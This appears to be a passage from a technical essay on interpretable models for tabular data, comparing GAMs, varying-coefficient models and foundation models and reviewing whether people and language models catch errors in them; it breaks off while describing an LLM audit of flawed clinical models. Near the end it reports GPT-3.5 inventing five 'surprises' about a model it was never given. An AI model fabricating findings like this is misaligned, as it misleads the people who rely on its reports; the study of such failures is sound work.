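Rudin and colleagues' evidence from real data is more convincing. The credit-scoring company FICO released a table with 23 features for a competition to explain opaque models, and the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed. Rudin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.806 for a two-layer interpretable additive model, 0.801 for logistic regression, 0.792 for an eight-layer neural network and 0.789 for boosted trees. The scores varied by about 0.025 between test sets, so these differences are negligible. A decision tree with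 seven leaves classified about 72% of cases correctly, the same as the neural network.

A quick test is to fit logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network with reasonable settings. If all three score about the same, there are probably many good models, and it is worth searching for one that people can read. Similar scores don't prove that no better model exists, since all three may have missed the same pattern.

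Noise reduces the gain possible from a better model but doesn't eliminate it. Loan defaults are noisy, yet the foundation model TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than the conventional models in tests by Baesens and colleagues. Rudin therefore takes the argument too far in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), which states that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't.

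### Meaningful columns and raw signals

Additive models work best when each column means something on its own, as a patient's age does and a single pixel does not. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each independently black or white with equal probability, and the task is to detect an edge, which exists when the pixels differ. Knowing one pixel leaves the chance of an edge at 50%, so both ANOVA curves are flat and all the variance is in the interaction between the pixels. If the answer depends on whether the number of black pixels among ten is odd, all the variance is in the ten-way interaction. A GAM, a GA2M or any other additive model whose terms each use at most nine features could do no better than guessing.

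Image recognition also tends to have little noise. Rudin gives the example that an image of a chair always contains a chair, while two people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Raw signals combine strong interactions with low noise, and both favor opaque models. Seet and colleagues similarly expect that neural networks will do best on very large datasets with poorly defined features, and that GAMs will lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate.

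The choice of columns can create or remove an interaction. Suppose the risk of default jumps when a borrower's debt exceeds 40% of their income. A GAM with separate curves for debt and income can't represent this rule, because €30,000 of debt is risky on an income of €50,000 but not on one of €100,000. If the ratio of debt to income is a column, one curve is enough. In the artificial example, adding the column x₄x₅ would reduce the best GAM's error from 1.281 to 1.031.

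To test whether the columns are the problem, an analyst can fit a curve to each column separately. If no column predicts the outcome on its own, but a flexible model using all of them predicts well, the information is in combinations of columns. The analyst can then ask someone who knows the field which ratios, differences or counts might matter, add them, and refit the interpretable model. If it now predicts as well as the flexible model, the original columns were the problem, not the form of the model.

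A readable model can help people find such improvements. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed reports and from electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods were no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could comment on the logistic models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin credits this with improving overall accuracy.

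### What a model learns from other tables

Before fitting, a GAM has no information about how tables usually behave beyond the assumptions in its form. A tabular foundation model has already learned from artificial tables which patterns are plausible. This pretraining can therefore lower the model's estimation error without preventing it from representing interactions.

In the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the EBM nearly matched a network trained on the same small table but was well behind TabICLv2, which weakens the case for using a simple model on a small table. Pretraining is the most likely reason for most of TabICLv2's lead, but the two networks also have different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

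GAMformer, which uses pretraining to estimate a GAM's curves, ranked only slightly ahead of an ordinary EBM without pairwise interactions. Curves in one feature are already fairly easy to estimate, so pretraining probably helps more with finding and estimating interactions. Results from Jia and colleagues support this. They gave an EBM interactions found by TabPFN, and these improved predictions more than interactions chosen by RuleFit, a tree-based method. The benefit therefore came from choosing good interactions, not just from allowing interactions among more features.

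Training a GA2M to imitate a foundation model can show whether GA2Ms are less accurate because they lack pretraining or because their form is too restrictive. The foundation model can label as many artificial rows as needed, so the imitating GA2M has almost no estimation error. If it closely reproduces the foundation model's predictions, a GA2M can represent what the foundation model learned, and the original GA2M had too little data to learn it. If a clear difference remains, the foundation model is using interactions that a GA2M can't represent. The artificial rows should resemble real cases, because the two models may differ on combinations of features that never occur.

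### When an interpretability constraint must raise the error

Dziugaite and colleagues show that, given enough rows, an interpretable class will be less accurate than the larger class if it contains no model as good as the larger class's best. This holds when the larger class has limited capacity (in their terms, a finite VC dimension). Estimation error then falls towards zero in both classes as rows accumulate, leaving only the difference in approximation error. In the artificial example, no amount of data can bring a GAM's error below 1.281.

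A constraint can also slow learning when there is little noise. The usual upper bound on estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class and n is the number of rows. But if some model in the class is almost perfect, the bound can shrink as C/n, which is much faster. Suppose the larger class has a capacity of 1,000 and contains an almost perfect model, while the interpretable class has a capacity of 100 and does not. With 100,000 rows, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for the larger class and about 0.03 for the interpretable one. The interpretable class then has higher approximation error and possibly higher estimation error too.

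These results are consistent with the argument from noise. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the work of Semenova and Rudin as the case in which interpretable models reduce estimation error much more than they increase approximation error. Which model is more accurate depends on the variance of the interactions the interpretable model omits, the noise, and the number of rows relative to the opaque model's capacity. An interpretable model has the best chance on a table with noisy outcomes, meaningful columns and a few thousand rows, at least against a network trained on that table alone. It is most likely to be less accurate when there are millions of rows, little noise and strong interactions among many features. Pretraining helps the opaque model mainly on small tables, where estimation error matters most.

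Even when an accurate readable model exists, it may be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of conditions, which predicts "yes" if a case meets every condition on at least one list. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find such a rule, even if one fits the data perfectly. The task becomes easy if the algorithm may instead return a long list of three-part conditions, but 20 yes-or-no features allow up to 64,000 such conditions, so the result may be unreadable. The difficulty of finding the three-list rule is a worst case, and practical searches often succeed. For example, Rudin and colleagues found their seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds.

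Dziugaite and colleagues analyze rules that people judge as a whole, not interpretability for single predictions. Their analysis therefore does not cover VCMs whose weights come from a large network over all the features. VCMs of this form add almost no approximation error.

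## What the coefficients tell a reader

A VCM calculates every prediction exactly from its coefficients, but other sets of coefficients can give the same predictions, and a coefficient often differs from the effect of changing its feature. Both limits apply to LocalGLMnet, which Richman and Wüthrich call a fully transparent network.

### Different coefficients for the same predictions

Suppose a lender's risk score is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is debt in units of €10,000 and x₂ is the number of missed payments. An applicant who owes €20,000 and has missed three payments scores 2 × 3 = 6. The table shows four VCMs that each compute f for every applicant.

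| Coefficient of debt | Coefficient of missed payments | Points from debt | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | x₁ = 2 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂/2 = 1.5 | x₁/2 = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2x₂ = 6 | −x₁ = −2 | 12 | −6 |

Depending on the model, the lender would tell the applicant that the score comes from debt, from missed payments, or equally from both. Under the last model, missing payments would even seem to have helped. More data can't show which explanation is right, because all four models give every possible applicant the same score.

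Zakrisson and Lindholm give a general form of the problem. If every feature can modify every coefficient, a model can move the whole term βⱼ(x)xⱼ to another feature, xₖ, by using the coefficient βₖ(x) = βⱼ(x)xⱼ/xₖ. This coefficient becomes very large when xₖ is close to zero, so a fitting algorithm is unlikely to learn it.

Smoother changes to the coefficients can also leave the prediction unchanged. For any function h(x), adding h(x)xₖ to the coefficient of xⱼ and subtracting h(x)xⱼ from the coefficient of xₖ changes the prediction by h(x)xₖxⱼ − h(x)xⱼxₖ, which is zero. Starting from the top row of the table, h = −1, h = −½ and h = 1 produce the other three rows.

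Accurate predictions are no evidence that a VCM's coefficients mean anything. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) give an extreme example in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*. They trained VCMs to detect triangles in artificial pictures, with one coefficient per pixel. One version, which used a very simple network to turn its internal numbers into coefficients, classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. They explain that the early layers had already computed the answer, so the later layers only had to produce coefficients that added up to it. Versions with a network better suited to images did highlight the triangles. The problem may be milder for tables, which have far fewer features than images have pixels.

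### How far one artificial test supports the coefficients

Both teams that developed these models for insurance acknowledge that the coefficients are not unique, but consider this a minor problem in practice. Richman and Wüthrich write that their tests on different configurations showed no such issues. Zakrisson and Lindholm say that their model recovered the "true" coefficients with reasonable accuracy. The only test with a known answer that either paper reports in detail is the same artificial function:

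x₁/2 − x₂²/4 + |x₃| sin(2x₃)/2 + x₄x₅/2 + x₅²x₆/8

The results for the first three terms are reassuring. Neither model learned an absurd coefficient such as x₂/x₁. Both correctly learned that the coefficient of x₁ is about 0.5 and that x₂ and x₃ don't interact with other features.

The results for interactions are less convincing. Zakrisson and Lindholm take x₅/4 and x₄/4 as the true coefficients of x₄ and x₅, and their model came close to both. But coefficients of x₅/2 and 0 would give the same predictions, since either pair contributes x₄x₅/2. The two features have the same distribution and play the same role in this product, so an algorithm that treats them alike will tend to split it evenly, and the close match reflects the algorithm more than the data.

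Zakrisson and Lindholm's model put the whole x₅²x₆/8 term in the coefficient of x₆. In LocalGLMnet, Richman and Wüthrich found the interaction in the coefficient of x₅ and saw no sign of it in that of x₆. They point out that the term can go to either feature or be split between them. LocalGLMnet may have split it, since their plot for x₆ averages over x₅ and would miss a part proportional to x₅². Either way, a reader of Zakrisson and Lindholm's coefficients would conclude that x₅ changes the effect of x₆, while a reader of LocalGLMnet's would conclude the reverse.

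Zakrisson and Lindholm also argue that an analyst who knows which features modify which coefficients will recover the original functions. This claim fails for x₄x₅/2. For any number c, adding cx₅ to the coefficient of x₄ and subtracting cx₄ from the coefficient of x₅ leaves the predictions and the lists of modifiers unchanged.

The test was also easy, with plenty of data and little correlation between features. On the French car insurance data, the two models had similar errors but quite different coefficients. Most of the coefficients in Zakrisson and Lindholm's model stayed close to those of the GLM, while LocalGLMnet's varied much more. Zakrisson and Lindholm suspect that many very different sets of coefficients fit these data about equally well. They couldn't check this because they didn't have LocalGLMnet's individual predictions.

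The evidence suggests that these algorithms tend to find simple coefficients on clean data with many rows, but it doesn't show that an insurer can treat a fitted coefficient as a fact about its customers.

### Coefficients and the effect of a change

People often read a coefficient as the amount by which the prediction changes when the feature increases by one. In a GLM this is correct, on the scale of the link function. In a VCM, changing a feature can also change the coefficients. By the product rule, the slope of the prediction in feature j is

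∂f/∂xⱼ = βⱼ(x) + Σₖ xₖ ∂βₖ(x)/∂xⱼ

The sum runs over all the features, including j itself, and if the intercept varies, its slope must be added too. In the lending example with the even split, the coefficient of debt is 1.5. The coefficient of missed payments is x₁/2, which rises by ½ for each extra unit of debt, and the applicant has three missed payments. The slope for debt is therefore 1.5 + 3 × ½ = 3, twice the coefficient. The slope is also twice the coefficient for x₄ and x₅ in the artificial test, so even a perfectly recovered "true" coefficient of x₄ is only half of its effect.

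This matters when a rejected applicant asks what to change. Suppose the lender accepts scores of 4 or less, so the applicant needs to lose 2 points. Paying off about €6,700 is enough, because 1.33 × 3 = 4. An adviser who read the coefficients would give different advice for each model:

| Coefficient of debt | Repayment it suggests | Score after that repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €6,700 | 4 |
| 0 | None would help | 6 |
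| 1.5 | €13,300 | 2 |
| 6 | €3,300 | 5 (still rejected) |

To see how a change would affect the prediction, the safe method is to run the model on the changed application. This works just as well for an opaque model, so a VCM of this kind has no advantage here. A lender could also report the slope, since software can differentiate the coefficient functions, as Richman and Wüthrich do to find interactions. But a slope is reliable only for small changes, and some features, such as the number of missed payments, change only in whole numbers. Neither method shows whether paying off debt would make the applicant more likely to repay the new loan, because a prediction model may not capture cause and effect.

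A feature's coefficient equals the slope for that feature if no coefficient, including the intercept, depends on it. In the blood pressure example, only age modified the coefficients, so the dose coefficient of 0.5 at age 60 is exactly the effect of one more milligram. No single coefficient gives the effect of age, which depends on the dose. Between ages 60 and 80, the predicted fall grows by 1 mmHg on a dose of 20 mg and by 3 mmHg on 40 mg. A doctor can work this out from the two curves.

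### Similar cases and repeated fits

TICL³ can give two nearly identical applicants different equations because their neighbours differ and because, as Eisenberg and colleagues note, the penalty may keep a different set of features for each. They measured how much the features' contributions changed between nearby cases. When all three methods explained the same predictions, the average change was 0.032 for both TICL³ and LIME, and 0.037 for KernelSHAP. On this measure, TICL³'s equations, which produce the predictions, were about as unstable as post hoc explanations of them.

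Stability alone is a poor goal, because an explanation that named the same feature for every applicant would be perfectly stable but uninformative. REAL-X, a network trained to pick out important features, was the most stable method in the comparison, with a change of only 0.004. But a simple classifier given only the features that REAL-X picked reproduced the model's prediction in 50% of cases, compared with 89% for TICL³.

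Similar applicants should sometimes get different explanations, for example when the risk jumps at a debt of €30,000 and they fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A lender can check whether a difference in coefficients matters by applying each applicant's equation to the other applicant. If both equations give nearly the same scores, the difference probably reflects an arbitrary choice between equivalent explanations. If the scores differ, the model treats the two applicants differently.

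The coefficients can also change when an analyst retrains the model. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study this in a neural model of time series. Each variable contributes a curve multiplied by positive functions of other variables, which act as effect modifiers. They prove that the data determine which variables modify which effects if several conditions hold. Two are especially relevant to VCMs:

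- No variable with a term of its own may modify another variable's term. A model of x₁x₂ in which each feature modifies the other's coefficient breaks this condition.
- The data must cover all combinations of the variables' values. If two variables always move together, different modifiers can fit every observed case and disagree only on combinations that never occurred.

Kuskova and colleagues propose two checks on a model's interactions. Before fitting, an analyst can compute the effective rank of the inputs, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. After fitting, the analyst can retrain the model from a different random start and compare the interactions. In air-quality data from Beijing, the inputs varied in enough independent directions and the interactions were stable. In data on countries' development, the inputs also varied in enough directions, but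 different runs found different interactions. In data on financial volatility, the inputs moved together so closely that the model couldn't recover any interactions reliably.

If two runs give different coefficients, that is a clear warning, but matching coefficients are weaker evidence that the data determine them. An algorithm that always splits x₄x₅ evenly will produce the same coefficients every time, even though the data don't favor that split.

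### Correlated features

Even in a plain GAM, the data may not determine the curves when features are identical or closely related, a problem statisticians call concurvity. Suppose two columns are identical and the outcome rises by 3 when their shared value x rises by 1. The curves 3x and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 1.5x and 1.5x, or 10x and −7x. If the columns are only closely related, one pair of curves fits best, but many others fit almost as well, so random noise can determine which pair the model learns.

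Features can cause concurvity without being linearly correlated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew a feature x₁ from a normal distribution, set a second feature x₂ to |x₁|, and used x₂ as the outcome. The two features have a correlation of zero, because x₂ is equally large for positive and negative values of x₁. But a neural additive model can predict the outcome from either feature, by learning the curve |x₁| or by using x₂ directly. The curves it learned for the two features had a correlation of 0.92, so a reader would have thought both features mattered.

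Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on California house prices, using 60 random starts. The curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of correlated features varied a lot between runs. Median income, which has little correlation with the other features, had nearly the same curve every time.

One way to reduce concurvity is to penalize correlations between the features' contributions. With this penalty, the curves for households and population were both nearly flat, which suggests that neither feature matters much once the model has the others. The penalty also raised the typical error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. It made the curves easier to read but didn't remove the ambiguity entirely. For pairs such as longitude and latitude, it tended to make the model rely on one feature, and the random start determined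 which one. Someone who saw only one run could therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about which feature matters.

Concurvity is worst when a GAM also contains a large network. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network whose last hidden layer produces more numbers per row than the table has rows. If these numbers are varied enough, the network can reproduce any curve exactly on the training data, so the data can't determine how to divide an effect between the curve and the network.

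The dropout method of Thielmann and colleagues trains each curve to match the average outcome at each value of its feature. But Kuskova and colleagues show that this average also includes the effects of everything correlated with the feature. For example, if older patients take higher doses, the age curve will include part of the dose's effect.

### Moving interactions into the curves

A GA2M has a similar problem even when its features are independent, because a surface can contain any part of the two curves for the same features. For the drug whose side effect is 4 percentage points more common in patients over 70 who take more than 30 mg, a GA2M could use flat curves and a surface that is 4 for this group and 0 for everyone else. It could also give the same predictions with curves that rise with age and dose and a surface that corrects them.

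Purification chooses one version. The algorithm in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* repeatedly subtracts the average of each row and column of the surface and adds it to the matching curve. If the four groups are equally large, it works as follows:

| Step | Surface: over 70, high dose | Over 70, low dose | Up to 70, high dose | Up to 70, low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
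| Move the average for each age group to the age curve | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the average for each dose group to the dose curve | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The age curve is now 2 above age 70 and 0 below it. Moving its average of 1 into the model's constant leaves the curve at +1 above 70 and −1 below. The dose curve also takes the values +1 and −1. The predictions have not changed. For older patients on a high dose, the total is still 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. This version is unique because each curve, and every row and column of the surface, must average to zero.

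The same calculation shows that "both risk factors together" and "at least one of the two" contain equally strong interactions with opposite signs, and otherwise differ only in the constant. A reader who compared the original surfaces would think the patterns were quite different.

Purified curves depend on which population the analyst averages over. In the drug example, the age curve rises by 2 points at age 70 if half of patients at every age take the high dose. If a tenth do, it rises by 0.4 points. Two hospitals could therefore publish different age curves for the same model, and both would be correct. The paper recommends averaging over the true distribution of the data, which analysts can only estimate.

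In the paper's models trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in the United States use to predict reoffending, the strength of the individual effects depended considerably on this choice of distribution. That matters to anyone auditing the score for bias. On California house prices, an unpurified surface for longitude and latitude seemed to place the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artefact.

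Purification matters less for programs such as the EBM, which fit the curves before the surfaces. In an EBM-style model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve, but it significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, which appeared in many of the model's interactions. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because the surfaces had hidden part of the noise.

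The same convention can make the explanation of a VCM unique. Suppose the average debt in the lending example is 1, the average number of missed payments is 0.5, and the two are independent. The applicant's score of 6 then consists of 0.5 points for the average applicant, 0.5 for above-average debt, 2.5 for above-average missed payments and 2.5 for the combination. All four VCMs in the first table give this breakdown. But the lender has to explain a joint effect as well as one number per feature, and a model in which all 20 features interact could have more than a million components.

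### Ways to make coefficients more meaningful

The most reliable remedy is to make each feature either a predictor, which has a coefficient, or an effect modifier, which changes the coefficients, but never both. For patients with the same effect modifiers, the model is then an ordinary linear regression. Its coefficients are unique unless the predictors are exact combinations of one another, and each coefficient is the true slope. The artificial test function fits this form without any loss of accuracy:

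[−x₂²/4 + |x₃| sin(2x₃)/2] + ½x₁ + (x₅/2)x₄ + (x₅²/8)x₆

The intercept in square brackets depends on x₂ and x₃, and x₅ modifies the coefficients of x₄ and x₆. On real data, nobody knows in advance which variables should have coefficients and which should modify them. A poor choice can reduce accuracy, as it probably did for Zhou and Hooker's boosted VCM on the energy use of buildings.

A coefficient is easier to plot if only a few features modify it, but this restriction rules out interactions among many features. Zakrisson and Lindholm's method allows a separate list of modifiers for each coefficient, and they recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data before removing any modifiers. Short lists still don't make the coefficients unique if two features modify each other's coefficients, so the analyst also has to choose one direction for each pair, for instance by letting age modify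 the effect of the dose but not the reverse.

A smoothness penalty, like the one in self-explaining networks, pulls the coefficients towards the slopes, but the two can't always match. In the lending example, the slopes are 3 for debt and 2 for missed payments. Using these as coefficients would give a score of 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12 instead of 6. A penalty strong enough to make the coefficients equal the slopes would remove the interaction from the model, so in practice the coefficients are a compromise between matching the slopes and keeping the interaction.

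Sparsity penalties shorten the explanation by setting coefficients to zero. For x₁x₂, such a penalty favors the models that assign all the points to one feature, but the choice between the two features may depend only on their scales. A feature with a zero coefficient can still have an influence, as in TICL³. Siems and colleagues found that, on the California data, a standard sparsity penalty removed more features and more detail from the curves than their penalty on correlations did.

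Averaging several models makes coefficients more stable. Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that an average of VCMs is itself a VCM, with averaged coefficients, and in their image tests averaging gave better explanations than single models did. But stable coefficients can still differ from the true slopes. For example, averaging the coefficients (x₂, 0) and (0, x₁) gives (x₂/2, x₁/2), which is half of each true slope.

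### What people can read from each type of model

The table covers the case where the features themselves are meaningful. "Unique components" means that only one set of weights, curves or coefficients of the given form produces the model's predictions.

| Model | Readable as a whole | Readable for one case | Unique components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless some features are exact combinations of others |
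| GAM | Yes, one curve per feature | Yes | Yes, if each curve averages zero and there is no exact concurvity |
| GA2M | Yes, if there are few surfaces | Yes | Only after purification for a stated population |
| VCM with a few modifiers that are not also predictors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the predictors vary enough among cases with the same modifiers |
| VCM with a few modifiers, where features modify each other's coefficients | Yes | Yes | No |
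| VCM with coefficients from a network or many trees over all features | No | Yes | No |
| Neural Additive Experts | Only the range of each feature's contribution | Yes | No |
| TICL³ | Only the shared linear model | Yes | No, the penalty selects one of many possible equations |
| GAM with an added network over all features | Only the curves | Only the curves' contributions | No |
| Ordinary network or foundation model with SHAP | No | Only through a post hoc explanation | No, though SHAP values are unique for a given model and reference population |

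## Whether people find errors in interpretable models

Interpretability helps with oversight only if people who read a model notice its errors. In the best-known case, readers found errors in a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

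The rule described a real pattern. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma column. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive care. They used logistic regression instead, where anyone could change the weight on asthma by hand.

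Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to data on 14,199 of the project's patients, 11% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model had 46 curves and ten surfaces, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The strange shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as 0.

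The work by Caruana and colleagues is good evidence that a readable model can make a dangerous error visible, but weak evidence that readers usually find such errors. They knew about the asthma problem before they fitted the GA2M, and they had helped to invent the method. They did not establish whether the terms for lung disease and chest pain were errors. Nobody had a full list of the model's errors, so nobody knows how many they missed.

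### Correcting a curve by hand

Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term is simple because each one averages zero over the training data, so the average score stays the same. Suppose a patient with asthma has a total log-odds score of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%, and the asthma term contributes −0.3. Deleting the term raises the risk to 13%. Redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.5 instead raises the risk to 20%. A doctor has to choose the term's new value, because few asthmatics in the data went without intensive care and the data therefore can't show which value is right. Software such as GAM Changer lets people redraw an EBM's curves and see how the change affects accuracy.

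Deleting the asthma term may remove only part of the error, because the curves for correlated features, such as chronic lung disease, can include some of the same effect. If the analyst instead drops the asthma column and retrains, those curves may include even more of it.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, which is to add a feature highly correlated with asthma and retrain the model. The new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. An obvious feature to add is how intensively the hospital treated each patient. But nobody knows this when deciding whether to admit someone, so the doctor would have to enter a hypothetical value, such as ordinary care.

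### Reading the plots correctly

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) had twelve doctors at a German university hospital review eight terms of a GA2M that predicts deaths in intensive care (*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*). Four of the terms agreed with medical knowledge and four did not. The doctors judged statements about each term's plot, such as whether a patient taking 35 breaths per minute has a lower predicted risk than one taking 30.

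The doctors were right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so people who knew the answer in two thirds of cases and guessed in the rest would score about the same. Yet the doctors' median rating of how well they understood a plot was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

The task was also easier than a real review. The doctors saw only eight of the model's 68 terms, and the researchers had already removed 157 implausible measurements that would have distorted the plots. The statements directed the doctors' attention to the important features of each curve.

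The doctors disagreed about which terms contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out of the model. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected this, because the question is very open to interpretation. But the purpose of a review is to decide which terms to leave out, and two doctors who start from the same GA2M could approve different models.

Complicated shapes, weak effects, outliers and bins of uneven width made the plots harder to read. Smoother curves would help with some of this, but they can also hide errors. Caruana and colleagues found that spline curves missed details that their GA2M picked up, such as small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Some jumps are noise, but others come from mistakes in the data. For example, GAMformer's curves showed a sudden drop where someone had filled in missing lung measurements.

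In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether people notice such traces. They planted flaws in census data on incomes and gave 11 data scientists the data, a fitted model and a set of plots. Six worked with a GAM and five with SHAP plots of boosted trees.

| Planted flaw | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age of 38 replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
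| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The participants found 11 of a possible 44 flaws, although Kaur and colleagues had asked each of them about the affected features. The first flaw even produced a spike in predicted income at age 38. The counts combine results from both kinds of plot, so they don't show how many flaws the GAM users found.

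Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many favored deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and some did so when the researchers had made up nonsensical plots. Experienced data scientists were less likely to make this mistake.

### Correcting single predictions

Most people who work with a model see one prediction at a time and decide whether to follow it, without ever reviewing the model as a whole. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on such decisions, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions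 were the same for everyone, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

The model had a flaw visible in its formula. It added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who did not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, people also estimated the price of a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People without a model were the most accurate, people with an opaque model were less accurate, and people with a visible formula were the least accurate.

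Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's prediction first had anchored them on a high price. The later experiments are consistent with this. When people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, the formula made no difference. In the last experiment, a notice that the apartment was unusual led people to correct the price more, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse than those who didn't. But the formula did not help people correct the mistake in any of the four experiments.

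The participants were laypeople working with one linear model, and doctors or loan officers might do better in their own field. Someone who studies a model before its release can still find a flaw that people overlook when the same formula appears next to each case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by looking at the coefficients, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

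None of these studies had people read varying coefficients, which could be harder. In a pilot, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction, probably because they remembered the coefficients from earlier apartments. With LocalGLMnet or TICL³, the coefficients can change from one apartment to the next, so people have no fixed price per bathroom to remember or question. People would probably find a VCM with one or two effect modifiers easier to learn.

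### More terms than anyone can check

Even eight coefficients may be too many to show with every case. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst at guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

Caruana and colleagues also fitted a GA2M with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They looked at the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, and did not try to read the whole model. These terms explain the three predictions, but an error like the asthma term would not appear among them because it lowers the predicted risk.

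Caruana and colleagues would rather show every term when a model has fewer than about 100. For larger models they recommend sorting the terms by importance, which can put an error that affects few people far down the list. Suppose a term adds d to the log-odds of death for a share p of patients and nothing for the rest. Its variance, a common measure of importance, is p(1 − p)d². An error of 1 point that affects 1% of patients changes those patients' odds of death by a factor of 2.7, but its variance is only 0.0099. A harmless effect of 0.2 points that applies to half of all patients has a variance of 0.0100, so it ranks slightly higher. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several measures, including the largest contribution a term makes for any patient, which would move the rare error up the list.

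Koike restricted BAM to smooth hills because fewer and simpler terms should make errors easier to find, but did not test whether people find more errors in the hills than in an EBM's heatmaps.

### Language models as readers

A language model can review hundreds of curves without fatigue and has some medical knowledge. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, used GPT-4 to examine an EBM fitted to the pneumonia data. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they supplied one curve at a time, as a list of intervals and values, and asked for anything abnormal. GPT-4 then combined its notes into a ranked list. They released the software as TalkToEBM, and Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, recommend the approach for debugging GAMs.

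GPT-4 flagged some real oddities, including negative values for albumin, a blood protein, and a drop in predicted risk at heart rates above 170. It also flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, which is probably a false alarm because very low blood pressure is a danger sign in patients this ill. The published list of six features does not include asthma, although this dataset made the asthma problem famous.

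Lengerich and colleagues present examples but give no rates of misses or false alarms. They report that GPT-3.5, when asked about surprises without being given a model, invented five. GPT-4, given the same request, replied that it had no model to look at.

Lengerich and colleagues also seem to have missed a mistake in one of their own examples. They asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. The age curve adds 0.29 to the log-odds at that age, and GPT-4 converted this into a 57.2% risk of death. They count the answer as correct, but it leaves out the model's constant. Since about 11% of the patients died, the log-odds for an average patient are about −2.1, and adding 0.29 gives a risk of about 14%. Evidently, a misreading of a curve can look plausible even to people who build GAMs.

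### An audit of models with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how often a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, missed errors and raised false alarms. They trained four kinds of model to predict death and disability, using data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Then they made copies with one planted error each. Some copies lowered the log-odds by 1 for a group of patients, which turns a 20% risk into 8%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump at an arbitrary threshold.

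GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 flawed and 8 clean models three times. It saw only the models' predictions on cases it chose, not their curves or weights.

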